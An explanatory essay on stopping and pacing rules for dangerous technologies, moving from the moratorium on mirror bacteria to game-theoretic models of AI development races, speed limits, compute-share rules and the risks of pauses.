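Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life mostly uses one form of each. A mirror-image bacterium, which nobody has made yet, would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned that such bacteria could evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, researchers describe how they began working towards a mirror cell themselves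 around 2018.

The evidence that mirror organisms would be dangerous comes from reasoning about biology, since creating one to test the danger would be the irreversible step. Dr Perrin, a member of the immunologists' association AAI, criticized the warning about these organisms for including too little on how the immune system might respond and which drugs might work (AAI, 2025). Answers to those questions could change the estimate of the risk, and scientists may be able to study some of the questions without making a living mirror organism.

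Containment worked for recombinant DNA but is less reassuring for mirror bacteria. Scientists could make accidents less likely by designing the bacteria to depend on nutrients found only in a laboratory, but Think Global Health argues that someone with moderate training could remove such safeguards. Deliberate release would therefore still be possible, which is the main argument for never creating the bacteria, even with better laboratories.

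Abandoning mirror bacteria would also sacrifice little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they don't exist yet and appear to have few substantial benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave their owners a military advantage and were already in use when experts raised the alarm. It estimates that mirror bacteria are probably at least ten years away, though a determined effort could shorten that. Mirror-image molecules may be useful in medicines, so a good rule would stop the creation of a living organism without stopping all work on its components, though deciding which work to allow is harder than agreeing that nobody should make the organism.

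A statement signed at a 2025 conference at Asilomar said that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed.

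The statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to create the organism. In practice this is abandonment unless someone pays for research that could meet that burden. A planner can tell whether a halt is still a delay by asking who is doing the research and when they will report. If nobody is doing it, the planner should judge the halt as permanent abandonment. That is easy to justify for mirror bacteria and much harder for work that could lead to vaccines.

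The US policy of July 2026 turned part of the appeal into a rule by classifying the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research. The policy therefore bars federal funding for it, but doesn't bind private laboratories or other governments. In Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, the synthetic biologist John Glass says almost everyone agrees that nobody should create mirror life, but the article reports that preventing it is proving difficult.

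## Making a stopping rule hold among competing firms and states

A planner who works out when development should stop must also get every developer to stop then. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask how far two such firms would take development.

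### How far two firms go when each can see the other

In the model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed. Each decides when to stop and can't restart. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good, and its hazard rate h depends on how far the leading firm has developed the technology. The danger is a step hazard, so it disappears once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built.

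A firm continues as long as more progress raises its profit at a faster rate than the hazard rate, h. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, progress raises a firm's profit by 30 percent a year if its market share stays the same. Taking customers from an equally advanced rival adds another 50 percent. The hazard rate starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year.

| Who decides | Development stops after | Chance of disaster by then |
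|---|---|---|
| Two firms bound to stop together | 1.0 years | 22% |
| One firm whose rival never started (lower bound) | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Two firms level with each other (upper bound) | 3.5 years | 78% |

If the firms could bind themselves to stop together, they would ignore the 50 percent, because one firm's new customers are the other's lost ones. They would stop when h reached 30 percent. Without such an agreement, Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading firm always stops somewhere between the two bounds. In the equilibrium they compute for this case, both firms stop together at the upper bound. (In an equilibrium, neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone.)

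The race ends at 3.5 years because each firm sees immediately when the other stops. At that point, a firm whose rival had just stopped would no longer find it worth continuing, even though it could pull ahead. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will too, so stopping won't leave it behind. If a firm stopped earlier, its rival would continue.

Visibility therefore ends this race, but far too late. The firms count only their own profits, but a disaster could also harm everyone else, so a planner would stop even before the point shown in the table's first row.

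### When firms detect a stop late or doubt each other

Suppose that when one firm stops, its rival notices only after a delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses customers and still faces the danger from its rival's work. If the delay is long enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant hazard. Write a for the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and c for the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

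(h − a + c)/(ρ × a)

In the paper's example, a is 50 percent a year, c is 25 percent, h is 100 percent and ρ is 10 percent, so the limit is 0.75/0.05 = 15 years. A firm would surely notice sooner than that if its rival's products stopped improving. Even beyond the limit, the firms could settle on an equilibrium in which both stop. Slow detection alone is therefore a weak reason to expect a race to disaster in this example. With shorter delays, each firm keeps going for a while, hoping the other will stop first, and the overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay.

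Mistrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average detection delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

- Below about 9 percent, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, they may race until disaster or stop immediately, depending on what each expects of the other.
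- Above 17 percent, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise race until it saw a stop. At 50 percent, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because racing is almost worthless when the hazard is 100 percent a year. A less dangerous technology can require firms to trust each other more. With a hazard of 60 percent, racing to disaster is the only outcome unless each firm believes there is more than a 38 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop.

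Faster detection can also make matters worse. If each firm puts that chance at about 8 percent, the two can still agree to stop on a common date when detection takes more than about 2.3 years. If detection takes between 7 months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather continue until it sees proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first is worthwhile only if detection takes less than 7 months. A government that pays for better monitoring should therefore check whether it will be fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

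### Why a larger disaster may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from a model in which two players race to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The first to launch pays a cost and wins the whole prize if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, both players suffer the same loss, D.

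A player who expects to be beaten compares launching first with letting the rival launch. The expected loss from disaster, P × D, is the same either way, so it cancels out. The player launches as soon as the prize is worth more than cost/(1 − P). A planner who counts both players' losses waits until the prize is worth more than

(cost + 2 × P × D)/(1 − P)

With a cost of 1, a 90 percent chance of safety and a loss of 50 per player, the planner's threshold is (1 + 10)/0.9, or about 12, while the racers launch at 1.1.

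| Who decides | Launches above, loss of 50 each | Launches above, loss of 500 each |
|---|---|---|
| A player about to be beaten | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| A player without rivals | 6.7 | 56.7 |
| A planner for both players | 12.2 | 112.2 |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region" because a player there launches even though it expects to lose by launching. A larger disaster widens the region but does not change the racers' threshold. Tan also infers that a "warning shot", a smaller accident that shows how bad a disaster could be, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the rewards.

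Players who consider themselves more careful than their rivals race even harder. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 50, and a player puts the risk at 10 percent if it launches and 20 percent if its rival does. Launching first then avoids an expected loss of 5, which is more than the cost of 1, so the player would launch even if the prize were worth nothing. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 500, launching first would avoid an expected loss of 50.

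### Which assumptions produce the disagreement

Tan assumes that the rival will launch if the player doesn't, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let the rival respond to restraint. These assumptions lead to different results with Tan's numbers if the prize is worth 3, which is inside the suicide region.

| The player's choice | Rival would hold back too | Rival is about to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Launch first | −3.3 | −3.3 |
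| Hold back | 0 | −5 |

A player should launch first if sure that the rival is about to launch, but hold back if sure that the rival will hold back, so mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. A RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon has such an equilibrium, but Tan replies that the model describes players who have not yet started to race.

Tan's result holds only for players who are sure the rival won't hold back. A larger disaster does deter a player who thinks the rival might. With a loss of 50, the player should hold back if the chance that the rival will do the same is above 34 percent. With a loss of 500, a chance above 3.4 percent is enough.

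The two models also differ in what a player keeps after stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops continues to earn from its existing technology. In Tan's, the loser gets nothing, which suits a contest for military dominance better than one between companies that sell similar products. Tan contrasts his race with a nuclear standoff, where holding back preserves the peace and a larger disaster does raise the threshold for attacking first.

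Evidence of how rivals respond to restraint can therefore help an analyst choose between the models. Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide if one developer's delay has led others to delay, and Tan's is better if rivals have used the delay to catch up.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people find restraint hard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the faster, unsafe option even when their own maximum risk was 90 percent, and the rate was not significantly lower than when that risk was 60 percent. Those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. Participants were also more likely to keep choosing it after both players had done so, which suggests that trust is hard to restore once a race has begun.

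### Changing what the racers stand to gain

Tan proposes two ways to raise the racers' threshold to the planner's. One is to share the prize. In the example, the thresholds match if the loser receives 45 percent of it. With equal shares, nobody gains by launching first. The racers would have to agree on the shares before anyone knew who would win, and trust the winner to pay.

The other is to make the first player to launch liable for 2 × D, or 100 in the example, on top of its own loss. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral worth twice the damage from a global catastrophe, and that no court would be left to collect damages after one. He therefore suggests that the developer lose its collateral if it launches without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows.

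That version needs much less money than his formula implies, because the formula assumes that the developer pays only when the system turns out to be unsafe, which happens one time in ten. If an uncertified launch always forfeits the deposit, a deposit of 10 raises the racers' threshold to 12.2. The hard part is then certification, which is useful only if the certifiers can tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

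### More competitors

The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the risk from AGI once it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects to lose from AGI. Mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public developer can each improve welfare in the model, but only in some circumstances.

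In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. Three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts. A shared rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4 percent.

Impatience and shared danger explain little of the difference. In the model, a lab discounts the future by 0.25 percent a month and counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds. If only these two factors mattered, it would refuse another month of delay only when that month reduced the cumulative hazard by less than 0.0075. The racing labs refuse months that would reduce it by 0.083. The rest of the difference comes from the wish to beat the other labs. This conclusion depends on Gan's choice to set the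 strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed.

If only one lab slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, without a speed limit, lowers the risk from 75 percent but still leaves it at 54 percent.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an agreement of that kind. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster as before, though the audits could reduce the danger by improving safety work.

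### A speed limit that adapts

A regulator who limits speed directly has to decide how fast is too fast, often knowing less about the danger than the developer does. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a speed limit that caps how far a firm may have expanded its technology by each date. The cap can apply to development or deployment, and a simple example is a limit on the number of early test users. The regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives, whether from use or with time, and a firm may stay below it without paying anything.

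The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. When the firm is less cautious than society, this cap gives the best worst-case result. The technology in the two-period example is worth 100 if safe and minus 400 if harmful, with a 15 percent chance of harm. If waiting is no longer an option, the regulator would allow adoption, for an expected gain of 25. The firm would bear only half of any harm, so it would hold back only if it believed the chance of harm was above a third, although society would want it to hold back at anything above 20 percent.

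Now suppose the firm has private evidence.

- If the evidence can never push the firm's belief above a third, the firm always adopts. The expected gain to society is still 25, because the beliefs that the evidence could produce must average 15 percent.
- If the evidence will show either that the technology is safe or that the chance of harm is 40 percent, the firm adopts only in the first case. That case has a probability of 62.5 percent, so the expected gain to society is 62.5.

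The firm's private knowledge can therefore only help. Any evidence bad enough to stop a reckless firm would also stop a cautious planner. No other rule can guarantee more than 25, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the same reasoning holds over many dates, when a firm may also go slowly because it expects to learn more.

A regulator needs less information to set the speed limit than to set the taxes in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, which require knowing how much damage each firm would bear. But the speed limit does not always give the best average result, and a regulator who knew exactly what the firm stood to lose might do better with a tax.

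A regulator would also keep to this rule later, because the cap at each date is the one it would choose if it started again with the evidence available by then. Other rules can have the same guarantee at first but then give the regulator a reason to break its promise. For example, a regulator might promise lower fees to firms that expand up to the limit. Once a firm has begun to expand, the regulator would do better to cancel the discount, because without it the firm would be freer to stop if it got bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only rule that has this guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to replace.

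The proof covers one firm and its regulator, and assumes that the regulator can observe and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the cap and who should decide. With several firms, the same cap has to bind all of them, or a firm that obeys it will fall behind one that doesn't.

A cap no longer protects anyone from bad news if the regulator raises it by the same amount each year whatever the evidence shows, and it becomes a ban if the regulator never raises it despite good news. Koh and Sanguanmoo think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was, in hindsight, premature, because continued scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

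### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

Regulators may want to promise both that the danger will never exceed some level and that safety rules will not let a rival overtake. Gan asks whether they can promise both when nobody knows how productive safety research is. A short delay improves safety a lot if the research is productive, but keeping the danger low could take years if it isn't.

His scenario covers the same 18 months of rapid progress, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The regulator promises two things:

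- A ceiling on the hazard rate of about 4.9 percent a month for the whole industry, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies.
- A deadline under which no stage of development arrives more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

Without any safety knowledge, the most powerful model would carry a state hazard 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes and gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months and the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline leaves 18 + 12 = 30 months. If research is less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as assumed, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

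Gan then constructs a rule that comes close to this limit. For the first year, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research. It then develops stronger models on the schedule it would have followed at full speed, exactly a year late. Computing power quadruples in the meantime, so development that would have used half of it now uses an eighth, and safety research gets the rest. The rule works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed.

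| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can it promise both? | Loss of services over five years | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% of the assumed value | No | – | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – | – |
| 69% | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 100% | Yes | 4% | 8% |

At the 69 percent limit, the rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The interruption is abrupt because customers get nothing for the first 30 months. The last row uses a version in which customers lose less, with seven and a half months of safety research at the start and some services during development. Better evidence about how well safety research works would therefore greatly reduce what customers lose when the promise is kept.

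The main inputs are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months, the 75 percent and the year it would take a rival to catch up. Gan inferred the assumed productivity from the project's judgement that a regime of independent risk assessments would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, treating that regime as a year's pause. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the 8 percent is what the judgements imply and not a forecast.

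Gan makes two other assumptions under which the rule is more likely to work: safety knowledge gained on early models still protects later ones, and the danger ends once the most powerful AI exists. If half of the safety knowledge becomes useless as models improve, the rule no longer works, even at the assumed productivity.

The monthly ceiling still allows a high total risk. At 4.9 percent a month for 30 months, the cumulative hazard could reach 1.48, which implies a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The total in Gan's scenario is much lower only because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator that cares about the total should also limit the cumulative hazard.

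### Proposals to pace AI development

Several groups asked the US government for such rules in 2026. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for an international effort to develop the tools to pace automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week later, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a country or worldwide. The group thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace development with little preparation.

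Amodei made a similar case in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Gan summarises it, slower gains in capability could allow a year or two for testing AI systems, understanding how they work and making them pursue the goals their developers intend. Amodei also thinks current models help safety researchers get much more done than they could a few years earlier. If he is right, a short delay could achieve a lot. But his argument includes no number that regulators could put into Gan's calculation.

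The AI Futures Project lists four options:

- Pause improvements in capability for a time and use all computing power to serve customers.
- Require companies to devote minimum shares of computing power to customers and to published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent.
- Make companies use older models, for example nine months behind the best, for their own AI research.
- Cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example at 1 percent a month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

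Giving customers all the computing power wastes much of the pause. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge then grows at half its usual speed, compared with more than twice its usual speed if the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety research. The latter is closer to what Amodei wants the time for.

Gan compares these options in ten versions of the scenario, each with different assumptions about how safety research works, and tunes each rule's settings for each version.

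| Rule | Least favourable version | Most favourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Risk falls 15 points | Risk falls 71 points |
| Pause with research power moved to safety | Risk falls 21 points | Risk falls 68 points |
| Older models for AI research | Risk rises 12 points | Risk falls 36 points |
| Cap on monthly risk | Risk rises 24 points | Risk falls 74 points |

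The first two rules do well because they move resources into safety research early. A cap delays development mainly near the end, when existing models are already dangerous. A lag on research models has the same weakness.

A cap fixes the danger, but the delay it requires depends on how productive safety research is. If that research were half as productive as assumed, the cap in Gan's main scenario would require 25 months of delay instead of 12. Under minimum shares, the dates are fixed and the uncertainty is about the danger. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares would raise the risk by about 5 points, because labs would spend longer with each dangerous model. A government that fears being overtaken may therefore prefer minimum shares, while one that is confident of its lead can accept a cap's uncertain delay.

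### Hazards that nobody can measure

A cap on monthly risk works only if assessors can estimate that risk, and they can learn very little about it from a record without catastrophes. A company that kept to 1 percent a month would have a 94 percent chance of getting through six months safely, compared with 84 percent for a company at 3 percent a month. Assessors would need evidence from tests and near misses, and someone would have to show that these predict catastrophes.

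Rules about computing power are easier to check but not simple. Regulators can detect large amounts of computing power and distinguish training a model from serving customers. Gan notes that they find it harder to tell safety research from capability research, and a company has a reason to label its work as safety. A regulator should be suspicious if reported spending on safety rises while development continues at the same speed and nobody publishes new safety results. Under a cap, a regulator should be suspicious if the official estimate stays just below the limit each time a company releases a much more capable model.

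### Rivals outside the rule

The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan uses that year as a fixed deadline and does not model how the rival would respond. The rival might speed up if it saw a chance to win, or slow down because it had less to fear.

If the rival is less careful, delay can increase the total risk. Suppose waiting a year would cut the leader's risk at launch from 20 to 10 percent, but a rival might launch first at a risk of 30 percent. Waiting then reduces the chance of catastrophe only if the chance of being overtaken is below 50 percent. Tan's warning about players who consider themselves more careful than everyone else applies to governments making this comparison, since each side may make the same calculation about the other.

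Inspections could help by showing that a rival is still far behind, which would let the leader take its time. But Tan argues that they could also cause a rush at the end, because a player who sees that its rival is about to finish may launch an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. He therefore recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the prize.

Governments can notice this failure early by regularly estimating the gap between themselves and the rival during a pause. If the gap closes faster than they expected, they have to shorten the pause or bring the rival into the agreement. They will miss the problem if they track only domestic companies' compliance.

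### Pauses that leave existing systems running

Models already in use still pose a state hazard while development is paused. In Gan's scenario, pausing early adds little risk because the first models are not very dangerous. At the usual level of safety research, a pause adds more risk than it removes if it starts after about month 16. By then the current model is dangerous, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. Just before development ends, the state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month. If researchers learned nothing during a pause at that point, the chance of catastrophe in the first month would be 45 percent.

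The restraint that Fudenberg and Koh found among firms that can see each other also weakens if the danger persists after firms stop. A firm that stops then gives up further profit only to keep the danger from growing, because stopping no longer makes it safe. In the first example in this section, two firms that were level would never find it worthwhile to stop, so the upper bound of 3.5 years would no longer hold.

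Computing power also accumulates during a pause, so developers may advance faster afterwards than they did before. This is dangerous if rapid steps carry more risk than slow ones. The AI Futures Project warns that development could speed up in this way when an international agreement ends. Regulators therefore have to decide before a pause begins which existing systems to restrict or withdraw, and how fast development may go afterwards.
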